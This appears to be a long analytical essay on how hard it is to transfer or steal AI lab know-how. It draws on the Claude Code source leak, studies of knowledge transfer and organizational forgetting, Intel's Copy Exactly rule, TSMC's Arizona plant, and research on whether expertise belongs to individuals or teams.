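Labs still have a good reason to turn skill into tools. At Meta in 2021, engineers restarted the training of OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times. A launch program at Argonne now does much of this work. The team there requests 522 machines, trains on 512 and keeps ten spare. On a Friday evening in May 2026, a run stopped producing output after 37 steps without an error message. The program waited 30 minutes, stopped the job, replaced one machine by guesswork and restarted the training, which continued until the team's allotted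 time ran out. A new employee can get the same automatic recovery by adding an option to a command, and so can anyone who copies the program.

The largest public example of such copying in 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. On March 31, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had accidentally published the tool's source code, around 500,000 lines. According to VentureBeat (2026), a routine release included a 59.8-megabyte internal debugging file, and thousands of developers were analyzing the code within hours. *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had forked the code more than 40,000 times by the time Anthropic removed it.

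Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, among the insights worth protecting. Their point that size makes an insight harder to steal didn't hold for Claude Code. It had nearly twice as many lines as Megatron-LM, but all of it fitted in one file that anyone could download.

Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the leaked Claude Code source revealed the tool's full architecture, unreleased features and internal data on model performance, and that this was the second such leak in just over a year. Other programmers soon rewrote the tool in Python and Rust. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) calls the rewrite the fastest-growing project in the history of the code-hosting site GitHub. Its popularity doesn't show how well it worked, but outside programmers were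 able to produce it without Anthropic's programmers.

The leak did not include Claude's weights or training code, so it is poor evidence of what a rival could do with a stolen training system. These reports also do not identify a competing product that improved because of the leak. AI companies increasingly bring trade-secret suits against competitors and former employees, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, but a suit is of little use against thousands of strangers who downloaded a file the company itself published.

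## Why know-how moves slowly even between willing partners

The programmers who copied Claude Code had nobody at Anthropic to ask about it. People at two factories owned by the same company can ask each other anything and don't have to hide their manuals, yet good methods often spread slowly between the factories. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, compared similar units within single firms and frequently found one performing twice as well as another, and occasionally ten times as well. He notes that General Motors had great difficulty moving manufacturing practices between its divisions.

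### Sticky information

In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, von Hippel (1994) argued that technical information is often costly to pass on. He called such information sticky, and defined its stickiness as the extra spending needed to move it to a given place in a form that a given user can use. Economists had earlier tended to treat information as almost free to pass on. Kenneth Arrow, for example, wrote in 1962 that sending it often costs very little, so an owner who sells it to one buyer can soon lose control of it.

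Stickiness depends on the user as well as the information. A mathematician can immediately use a program for drawing fractals, but an artist who wants fractal pictures may have to learn some mathematics first. Von Hippel also counts any price the owner charges for access toward stickiness, so sticky information is a broader category than tacit knowledge.

Sometimes know-how moves slowly because there is so much of it. A new machine may fail because of any one of thousands of details about the place where it runs, and nobody knows in advance which one. Von Hippel quotes a physicist who told Collins that an attempt to copy a gravitational wave detector could fail if the original technician always weighed down the glued parts with a copy of the journal Physical Review and forgot to mention it.

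Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied 27 breakdowns of machines that assemble circuit boards. The engineers who had designed the machines worked in a laboratory two to three hours' drive from the factory. They traveled between the two sites about twice per problem on average, and seven times in some cases. No single fact they needed was hard to send, but they couldn't tell which facts to ask for until they had tried things on the broken machine.

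Von Hippel takes his cost figures from David Teece's *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (1977), which covers 26 projects where companies transferred a manufacturing technology to another country. Teece measured the difficulty of each transfer by what the companies spent on passing on and absorbing knowledge such as quality control and ways of organizing the work. He excluded the cost of the machines, blueprints and technical specifications. The remaining spending averaged 19 percent of total project cost and ranged from 2 to 59 percent.

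Teece's figures show that transferring know-how cost a substantial amount even with a full set of blueprints, and that the cost varied enormously from project to project. They don't measure how much of the know-how was tacit, because many of the manufacturing procedures he counted could have been written down.

### Not knowing what matters, and not knowing enough to learn

Causal ambiguity means not knowing which features of a practice make it work. In the strict sense, which Szulanski takes from the economists Steven Lippman and Richard Rumelt, people can't work out exactly why a copy succeeded or failed even after seeing the result. This differs from being unable to put a skill into words, because a factory manager may be able to describe every step of a process without knowing which steps are essential. OpenAI's researchers had the same problem with their robot-training code, which specified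 every detail, including one that made performance worse.

Absorptive capacity is a recipient's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who popularized the term in 1990, argued that it depends largely on what the recipient already knows, including what it has learned from its own research and manufacturing. Von Hippel cites a study by Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev, which found that countries borrowed little from foreign agricultural research unless they did some of their own.

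### Szulanski's 122 transfers

Szulanski wanted to know which of these obstacles matters most when a company tries to copy its own best practice. Managers usually blamed motivation, citing jealousy between divisions, a lack of incentives, and the habit of rejecting anything "not invented here".

More than 60 companies showed interest in the study and eight completed it, including Chevron, Rank Xerox and the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente. Szulanski asked them to choose important practices that many people had to carry out together, and to prefer transfers that had been difficult. The practices ranged from software development procedures to accounting methods. For each transfer he sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit that wanted it and a third party. He received 271 replies about 122 transfers of 38 practices.

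He used the replies to score nine possible barriers and five measures of difficulty, such as delays, budget overruns and unexpected problems after the recipient started using the practice. He then compared the two groups using canonical correlation. This method combines the standardized barrier scores into one weighted sum and the standardized difficulty scores into another, using the weights that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87, so the two sums shared about 75 percent of their variance.

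| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Distant or laborious relationship between the units | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Unsupportive organization | 0.10 |
| Source seems unreliable | 0.09 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient is bad at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

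A recipient whose absorptive capacity was one standard deviation worse had a barrier score 0.53 higher, other things being equal. The same change in the source's motivation added only 0.05. Szulanski suggests that the negative weight may reflect the timing of his survey, four to eight months after the recipient began using the practice, when units that were good at sticking to routines may still have been unlearning the old one.

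The main analysis used only 87 of the 271 replies, because many people skipped the questions about delays and budgets. A second analysis dropped those questions and used 142 replies. The three largest weights stayed in the same order but the smaller ones shifted, so the ranking of the minor barriers means little. The data show only correlation, and transfers that companies had abandoned are mostly missing.

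Szulanski also chose companies that had strong incentives to share practices and were already trying to, so his result is poor evidence that motivation never matters. A rival lab's engineers would refuse to help at all. He found that when people mostly want a transfer to succeed, success depends on whether the recipient knows enough to learn. A thief wants the transfer to succeed, so the knowledge of the thief's own engineers should matter a great deal, and the thief has no relationship with the source to rely on.

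### Copy everything, including the paint

Intel, the American chipmaker, found a way to transfer a manufacturing process without knowing which parts of it mattered. Making chips takes a long series of steps that affect one another. Intel used to let each new factory improve the process or switch to newer equipment when taking it over from the development line. With one generation of chips in the years before Intel adopted the new method, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and the factory needed about a year to match the original yield, the share of chips that work.

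From the next generation on, Intel imposed a rule called Copy Exactly. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless this was physically impossible or a change brought an overwhelming advantage. They matched even the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends. If a measurement in the new factory was off, they had to find the cause instead of adjusting another setting to compensate. Small details could matter, as the length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect on production.

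The rule was unpopular with engineers, who normally earn credit for improving things. In *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk published by Stanford's entrepreneurship program, STVP, an Intel leader recalls that the staff asked whether they could vote on it. He counted 21 people in the room and told them he had 22 votes. The factories ended up with the same paint and tiles.

Copying everything also makes faults easier to find. If a new factory differs from the old one in 20 ways, any of which could matter alone or in combination, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations to consider. With two differences there are four. When Intel's engineers found a subtle fault in the metal wiring of chips from a factory built under the rule, they had only two possible causes to check, and within a week a test traced the fault to a typing error in a process recipe.

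Intel's first two factories under the rule matched the yields of the development line, though these are the company's own results and each generation of chips differed from the last in other ways too. Jensen and Szulanski found similar evidence in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, which analyzed 122 transfers of practices within firms. Contrary to what they had expected, they found that adapting a practice made it harder to move across borders. This may be partly because difficult transfers need more adapting.

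Copy Exactly took a lot of cooperation. Engineers from both sites inspected both production lines, and managers introduced each change at both sites within a week or on an agreed schedule. Intel's engineers also warned against using the rule to develop a new process, because development depends on changing things.

### TSMC in Arizona

The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, faces the same problem on a larger scale. After announcing in 2020 that it would build factories in Arizona, it moved people there as well as equipment. Viola Zhou reported in Rest of World in April 2024 that about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan, and that TSMC had sent newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training.

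TSMC's first Arizona factory was supposed to reach full production in 2024, but labor problems delayed this until 2025, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan* also mentions differences in work culture. TSMC had to settle a dispute with construction unions, so the delay isn't a reliable measure of how long the know-how took to transfer.

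Once the machines were running, the transfer went well. The factory began making trial wafers in April 2024. By October, Rick Cassidy, the president of TSMC's American business, said that its yield was 4 percent better than at comparable factories in Taiwan. In January 2026 the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said more cautiously that key measures at the Arizona factories were approaching the level of advanced manufacturing in Taiwan, as Wang and Kuo report in *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*. Both statements may be accurate, since Cassidy was describing only yield and Wei several measures. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first factory was contributing to profits by July 2026.

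Running factories abroad still costs more. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer forecast that new overseas factories would lower the company's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later.

When TSMC moved a process to its Arizona factory, it owned both sites, had the complete documents and already ran the process at home. It still sent hundreds of experienced people. The high yields show that this approach can work, but not how the Arizona factory would have done with the documents alone.

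### Machines with training and without it

That comparison requires similar plants that received different kinds of help. The economist Michela Giorcelli found two such cases from the 1950s.

After the Second World War, the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American firms and learn how they worked, and it helped Italian companies obtain advanced machines. An unexpected budget cut excluded some companies that had already qualified, and *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) uses them as a comparison group. Companies that sent managers to America survived longer than the excluded companies and had higher sales and productivity for at least 15 years. Companies that received only machines also improved, but their gains didn't last.

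Giorcelli and Li, in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (2021), studied large industrial plants that the Soviet Union helped China to build. Some plants received Soviet equipment and know-how, including training. A second group received only the equipment, and China finished a third group by itself after delays and the collapse of the Sino-Soviet alliance. Plants that received both equipment and know-how did much better for decades, while the benefit of equipment alone was short-lived.

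These are the strongest studies on the question because chance played a large part in deciding who got what. They don't show that the know-how was impossible to write down, since a visiting manager may have learned things that would fit in a textbook, and they compare training with machines rather than with documents. But the lasting gains suggest that people who understand a method can keep it working and improve it as conditions change, which matters because experience can fade.

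### An outsider with only the papers

Someone who steals a lab's documents gets roughly the specifications and drawings, which Teece left out of his figures, and must still pay for the rest. If Teece's average applied, that cost would be too small to stop a rich company or a government. But his recipients had a willing teacher, so a thief would probably pay more. Weapons designers at Livermore, an American nuclear laboratory, failed with documents from Los Alamos, even though the two laboratories were on the same side.

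The obvious objection is that AI research isn't much like manufacturing. Intel needed inspections, committees and a good deal of authority to reproduce a manufacturing process, but a thief can copy a training program perfectly in minutes without knowing which parts of it make it work.

This objection is largely right about repeating a training run with the same data and chips. A thief with different chips must change the program, as Argonne's engineers did, and each change adds another possible cause when the loss goes wrong. Building the next model also requires changes, which is why Intel's engineers kept Copy Exactly out of development.

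## Learning curves and forgetting in organizations

Factories usually keep getting better at a process after they start running it. In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright noticed that each time an airplane maker doubled the number of planes it had built, the labor, materials and overhead for the next plane fell by about 20 percent. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, credits Wright's estimates with making the "20 percent learning curve" a standard idea in engineering.

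A learning curve describes how unit cost falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. Despite the name, the fall can come from better machines as well as from people learning. According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it.

If AI labs get better at training models by doing it, a newcomer with copied files may still have to pay for its own practice. Experience can also fade, in which case a lab has to keep practicing to maintain its skill.

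### The formula, with and without forgetting

Let C be the cost of the next unit and K the company's stock of experience. The learning curve is then

C = aK^(−b)

where a is the cost when K equals 1, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. Doubling K multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For a 20 percent fall, 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, so b is about 0.322. In the simplest version K is the number of units the company has ever made, and a company that stops production for ten years can resume exactly where it left off.

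Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed this in 1990 by letting experience decay:

K(this month) = δ × K(last month) + last month's output

Here δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, no experience is lost. Organizational forgetting is the loss of production experience over time through turnover, disuse or change. It can happen even if no individual forgets anything, because the people with the experience may leave.

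Suppose a company's first unit takes 1,000 hours of labor, and each doubling of experience cuts the labor per unit by 20 percent. The company makes ten units a month for two years, none in the third year, and ten a month again in the fourth.

| Time | K if nothing fades | Hours for next unit | K if 4 percent fades each month | Hours for next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
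| End of year 1 | 121 | 214 | 97 | 229 |
| End of year 2 | 241 | 171 | 157 | 197 |
| End of year 3 (idle) | 241 | 171 | 96 | 230 |
| End of year 4 | 361 | 150 | 156 | 197 |

With forgetting, the idle year cancels all the progress of the second year. The company also loses experience while it is working. At ten units a month, K can never rise above 10/(1 − 0.96), or 250, where each month's loss equals each month's output, so the cost never falls below 169 hours. A competitor making 20 units a month levels off at a K of 500 and a cost of 135 hours, and it keeps this advantage as long as it produces more than the first company.

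### Two estimates from the same shipyards

Argote, Beckman and Epple tested the idea on Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. According to a summary by the writer Hidalgo, quoted by the blogger kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the yards lost 15 to 25 percent of their experience a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building for a year would keep 3 to 14 percent of its experience.

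Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records in the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships. He found much less forgetting and thought the true rate might well be zero. Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3 to 6 percent a month, which would leave 48 to 69 percent of the knowledge after a year.

Estimates of how much the yards had learned in the first place were shaky too. They changed when Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, accounted for the yards' investment in equipment. He also found that some of the productivity gain came from building worse ships.

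### An airliner that got harder to build

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, at between 4 and 42 a year. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labor, about a sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours rose. Benkard found that an ordinary learning curve fitted the first 112 planes well and the rest badly. When he added forgetting to the model, its squared errors fell by more than three quarters. He estimated that Lockheed kept 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next, or 61 percent over a year.

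He attributes part of the loss to layoffs, since Lockheed often couldn't rehire the same people when orders recovered. The union contract made this worse by letting senior workers claim better jobs as they came open and push junior workers out of theirs during layoffs. A single opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

In 1978 Lockheed also began building a version with a shorter fuselage in the same factories. Benkard estimated that only about 70 percent of the production tasks overlapped between the two versions. He had also found that labor hours fell by 35 to 40 percent with each doubling of retained experience. Taken literally, these figures mean that starting the new version with 70 percent of the usual experience added 25 to 30 percent to the labor on its first planes. At another production facility, Egelman, Epple and colleagues found no significant transfer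 of knowledge between the main product family and other products.

Some economists doubt that Lockheed forgot much. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated forgetting by leaving out other influences on cost. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that costs for the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80, rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. The economists think supervisors and managers preserved the knowledge of how to build the planes by working on the production line during the strikes.

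A strike is a weak test, though. Lockheed's 1977 strike lasted three months, and at Benkard's rates a stoppage that long would add only 8 or 9 percent to the hours per plane, which is consistent with both views. The quick recovery fits Kleiner and colleagues' view better, but strikers usually return to their old jobs, unlike many laid-off workers. Benkard also points out that hours peaked again in 1980, more than two years after the strike.

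His data can't show whether the forgetting happened because workers' skills decayed or because the company lost workers. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, tried to separate these causes using records from ambulance companies, and found that skill decay accounted for a sizable part of the forgetting.

### A car plant where the new shift did better

The most detailed evidence on where experience is held comes from a car factory. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses records of several hundred operations on each of about 190,000 cars that one plant built in a year. The automaker had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and introduced teamwork, so the plant was almost starting again. Average defects per car fell from about 70 to 20 in the first eight weeks, then gradually to about 10.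 Each doubling of output cut defects by roughly 19 percent, close to Wright's figure for the cost of airplanes.

Seven weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent one week watching the first shift. The new workers made fewer mistakes than the first shift from the beginning, and their defect rate averaged 5 to 10 percent lower over the year. This suggests that the experience was not held mainly by the first-shift workers. The workstations that caused the most trouble on one shift tended to do so on the other. Absences made little difference to quality.

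Levitt and colleagues concluded that much of the experience was in the plant's equipment and organization, for example in adjusted tools or redesigned workstations. In the version published the following year, they added that the workers had still been an important channel for the learning. A worker may notice that a part keeps slipping, and once an engineer has changed the fixture, the next worker doesn't need to know about the problem. The new shift may also have learned a lot in its week of watching, but that wouldn't explain why it did better than the people it had watched.

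New models started out with more defects, even though the building and most of the people were the same. The second model's early cars had far more defects than the established model, and it took four weeks to catch up. The third model still had twice as many defects as the others at the end of the year. While the plant was getting it started, defects on the model most similar to it rose by almost 30 percent.

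The plant's records also gave a high estimate of forgetting, 3 to 7 percent a week. However, adding forgetting to the learning curve barely improved its fit, so this estimate deserves little weight.

| Case | Estimated loss of experience | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote, Beckman and Epple | 15–25 percent a month | 3–14 percent |
| Liberty ships, Thompson | 0–6 percent a month | 48–100 percent |
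| L-1011, Benkard | 4 percent a month | 61 percent |
| Car plant, Levitt and colleagues | 3–7 percent a week | 2–16 percent |

The two highest estimates have the weakest support. If the other two are about right, an organization that pauses for a year loses between none and half of its experience.

### Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons program had a much longer pause. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. Government factories had made Fogbank in the 1980s, but they closed in the 1990s, and the government dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. According to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material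 had retired or left.

NNSA anticipated the problem. In 2000 it planned to build a new factory early enough for two years of trial production, practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. It then dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, though it had warned against that assumption in its review of an earlier warhead. Money for the pilot plant ran out after 2003, although some work resumed the next year, and the new factory opened about a year late.

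In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", but still had to postpone the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to the revived substitute, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant ready.

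In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe but agreed that the departure of experienced staff had made the work harder. It had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008 and described the new material as at least as good as the old.

The records, people and factory disappeared together, so the case doesn't show which loss mattered most. GAO also noted that the factory opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed. The factory opened around spring 2006 and was making good material two years later, the time planners had allowed for relearning. NNSA recovered the skill without most of the original staff, but with help from the rest of the weapons complex and from private companies.

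The weapons laboratories now try to avoid losing knowledge. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) published a magazine issue on how it preserves, protects and shares knowledge, covering both its research archive and its classification rules.

### Do training runs follow a curve?

Frontier labs don't publish how many large training runs they do or what each one costs, so outsiders can't fit a learning curve to them. If a lab's cost per run fell 20 percent each time its total number of runs doubled, its fifth run would cost about 60 percent as much as its first, and a rival that had done only one would be at a serious disadvantage.

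This assumes that training runs are alike. Lockheed's planes were close copies of one another, but a lab has little reason to train the same model twice. It changes the size, the data, the architecture or the chips, so only part of its experience carries over. Airplane makers avoid such changes for this reason. Executives told Benkard that even a change meant to improve efficiency can set production back by upsetting workers' routines.

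Public projects have recently had trouble with these changes. Marin had loss spikes, and Argonne had failed runs at 80 billion parameters, when each team moved up from a smaller model that had trained successfully. Both teams had a harder run the second time despite having more experience, much as the car plant did with its new models.

Labs get most of their practice from small experiments, such as the ablations for SmolLM3. In the formula, each experiment adds to K, but less than a full-size run would. Benkard similarly counted each plane of one version of the L-1011 as a fraction of a plane of the other version.

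For AI, that fraction probably depends on the problem. It is high for learning rates, which can be transferred to larger models with rules such as muP, and close to zero for faults like SmolLM3's shared random seed, which the ablations did not reveal.

Disuse is probably a smaller danger for a lab than it was for Lockheed, because a lab can keep running experiments between its main training runs. Turnover may matter more, depending on how much of the skill individuals hold. Experience can also become obsolete even if no one forgets it. For example, what the BLOOM team learned about overflows in FP16 would not have helped Argonne's engineers with rounding errors in BF16.

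Benkard distinguishes industries such as shipbuilding, where workers improve by repeating a task, from industries such as chipmaking, where engineers keep making small adjustments to the process. Model training is much closer to chipmaking. Nobody repeats a task by hand thousands of times, and many of the engineers' adjustments end up in code, such as Argonne's launch program. Because code can be copied, it is easier to steal than the car plant's improved workstations.

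A newcomer can also start partway along the learning curve by using what others have published. For example, the groups that trained their models on DeepSeek-R1's worked answers didn't need DeepSeek's experience with reinforcement learning, because the answers already reflected it.

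## Whether expertise belongs to the person or the team

A lab that lacks experience can hire people who have it, but how much it gains depends on whether they can still use their skill without their former colleagues.

### Two hypotheses

Divide what a person achieves at work into three parts:

output = P + E + T

A researcher's performance can be divided into three parts: what they can do anywhere (P); what their employer supplies, such as equipment, data and support staff (E); and what they gain from having worked with their current colleagues before (T). Under the personal hypothesis, T is close to zero, so expertise belongs to individuals. Under the team hypothesis, T is large and takes years to build.

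| Event | Personal hypothesis | Team hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| One person moves to an equally good employer | Performs as before | Does worse until new working relationships form |
| A group moves together | Performs as before, with no benefit from moving together | Avoids most of the loss that a lone mover suffers |
| A colleague leaves for good | An equally able replacement restores the output | The people left behind do worse for years |

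Both hypotheses predict that performance will fall when someone moves to a worse-equipped employer, because E is smaller there. A drop after a move is therefore not enough to show that the team mattered.

### Star analysts who changed banks

In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 through 1996. An analyst studies the companies in one industry and advises large investors on their shares. They counted analysts as stars if those investors ranked them in the top four for an industry in the annual poll by the magazine Institutional Investor. The job suited their question because little besides the employer changes when an analyst switches banks. Most analysts lived around New York, and movers kept the same industry and clients. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85 percent thought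 an analyst's performance had nothing to do with the bank.

After a move, the star analysts' performance fell by about 20 percent on average, and it had not recovered five years later. Stars who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one did worst. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years and then matched the analysts who had stayed. Those who moved from a small bank to a big one often didn't decline, but they didn't improve either.

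One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill would have found in under an hour. That loss came from leaving the firm's resources behind. The journal article *Can They Take It With Them?* provides evidence that expertise also belongs to the team. It reports that performance declined especially sharply among star analysts who moved alone, but did not decline significantly, even in the long term, among those who took colleagues along.

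This favors the team hypothesis, but a bank that hires an analyst's whole team is probably also spending more on that business, which would raise E. Moving together didn't guarantee success. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people to the American arm of a British bank that was trying to grow. Most of the stars left within two years because they couldn't rebuild their business there.

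MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* describes research on American football which found that whether a star can repeat the performance elsewhere sometimes depends on the nature of the job.

### Surgeons in more than one hospital

People who change jobs also get older and gain experience, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the move itself. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) avoids this problem by studying heart surgeons who worked in several hospitals at about the same time. The data cover more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals, while the nurses and technicians stayed at their own.

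Huckman and Pisano estimated each patient's risk of dying in the hospital, adjusting for how ill the patient was and how well the surgeon and the hospital had done in the previous quarter. The average predicted risk was 1.8 percent. When a surgeon had recently done one standard deviation more operations at the same hospital, the risk was 0.34 percentage points lower. When the same increase was at other hospitals, the risk was 0.01 points lower, which is indistinguishable from zero.

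Practice at one hospital did almost nothing for a surgeon's patients at another. But surgeons with poor results across all their hospitals in one quarter also tended to have poor results in the next, so skill depended partly on the individual surgeon.

A busy surgeon may get better results simply because the hospital assigns its best staff to them in order to keep their business. To test this, Huckman and Pisano controlled for each surgeon's share of the hospital's operations. Experience at the hospital still helped, but the difference between experience there and experience elsewhere was no longer statistically significant. The study also cannot fully separate the benefit of knowing the staff from that of knowing the building and equipment, and only the staff could move with the surgeon.

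*Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (Chen, 2020) comes closer to isolating the effect of the people. It uses American Medicare records for two heart procedures to measure how much the doctor performing the procedure had previously worked with the patient's other hospital doctors. One standard deviation more shared experience cut deaths within 30 days by 10 to 13 percent.

Another study of surgeons, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, covers 71 heart surgeons and more than 6,500 operations in the ten years after a new procedure appeared. It suggests that practice with the procedure itself helped more than practice with related ones, but that its benefits were also more specific to the hospital where the surgeon had gained it.

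### Inventors and scientists who lost a colleague

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied collaborations that ended because an inventor died, not because anyone chose to end them. They used American tax and patent records to find 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and matched each one with a living inventor who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared the co-inventors of the deceased with those of the living inventors, about 14,000 people in each group.

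Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4 percent less than the comparison group, and their patents, weighted by later citations, were down 15 percent. Co-inventors who had worked for a different employer were also affected. Inventors who had worked for the same employer as the deceased but never shared a patent with them were not, and even patented slightly more. The survivors had therefore lost a working relationship that didn't depend on sharing an employer.

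Inventors lost more after a co-inventor's death if the two had collaborated more. Jaravel and colleagues also found that the value of a partnership grew as two people worked together, which fits the team hypothesis better than the idea that some pairs suit each other from the start. However, most of the missing patents were those the pair would have made together. The survivors' other patents fell much less, so they kept most of their ability to work with other people.

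Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that American inventors who depended on teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. Those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. The new employers may have picked the most promising groups, so moving together may explain only part of the gain.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) points more toward individuals than teams. It examined 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly, and 5,267 pairings of a star with a coauthor. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed down. If the decline came from teams losing a member, the closest and most recent collaborators should have lost clearly more than the rest, but the difference was small and statistically insignificant. Coauthors working on similar topics lost the most.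 The paper concluded that the stars had been an irreplaceable source of ideas, which would mean that a lab can acquire such a source by hiring the person.

Losing a scientist doesn't always set back the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) studied the subfields of 452 life scientists who died early. They found that collaborators published far fewer papers there afterward, but that outsiders published 8.6 percent more, and that these papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

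### How far AI researchers resemble them

The surgeons are the weakest comparison. A surgical team has to coordinate within minutes, often with hardly a word, whereas an AI team can read the logs, discuss them overnight and restart a failed run from a checkpoint. Familiarity should therefore matter less in AI, except when a large run is failing and each hour of idle chips is expensive.

Analysts are a closer comparison in one respect. When they change jobs, they keep their knowledge of an industry, much as AI researchers keep their knowledge of published methods, but they lose the old bank's databases and assistants. An AI researcher also loses access to the old lab's internal code, training data and, most importantly, chips. Some of the software is public, so someone who has used torchtitan or Megatron-LM can use it again at the next lab. A well-equipped new lab has its own tools in place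 of the rest, and these help a newcomer much as the improved workstations helped the car plant's second shift.

Inventors are the best match for AI researchers, since they work in small groups on technical problems for months or years. But patent records include only the results that a firm chooses to publish, and AI labs keep many of their best results secret.

The pace of AI research is a larger difference than any of these. The analysts who moved between similar banks needed two years to recover, and an insight in AI may be worthless by then.

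### Meta's new lab

In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired well-known researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. They were a new group rather than an existing team. With plenty of chips, such a group should reach the frontier quickly if expertise belongs to the person, but should take years if it belongs to the team.

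Meta claimed in *Muse Wonder* (October 2026) that its new models had state-of-the-art performance on tasks that an AI agent carries out for a user. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder a score of 44 on its Intelligence Index in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (November 2026), and gave Anthropic's strongest public model 65 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The 44 does not apply to the version called Muse Wonder Full. Meta had also worked on lowering cost, since its smaller Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Wonder's cost per task.

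So about 15 months after the hiring, Meta had a competent family of models and was still well behind. That is what the team hypothesis predicts, but other explanations fit too:

- Compute probably doesn't explain the gap. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) puts Meta's three-year plan for AI in the United States at more than $600 billion. But planned spending isn't the same as working chips, and Meta may have trained Muse on fewer than its rivals used.
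- Data may explain some of it. A company whose customers have used its coding agents for longer has more examples of what goes wrong.
- Time could explain nearly all of it. If AI researchers recover as slowly as the analysts did, those who joined in mid-2025 won't be back to their old level until about mid-2027.
- Management could have made things worse. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported in September that Tulloch had put off leaving until Muse launched. A lab that keeps losing senior people has little chance to build team knowledge.

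Nobody can observe what Meta would have built without the new staff, so the case can't show how much they added. It does count against the strongest form of the personal hypothesis, that a rich company can reach the frontier within a year or so by hiring enough good people. The newcomers knew how their old labs had trained models in 2025, but their former colleagues then spent another year improving on those methods.

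### Labs founded by people who left together

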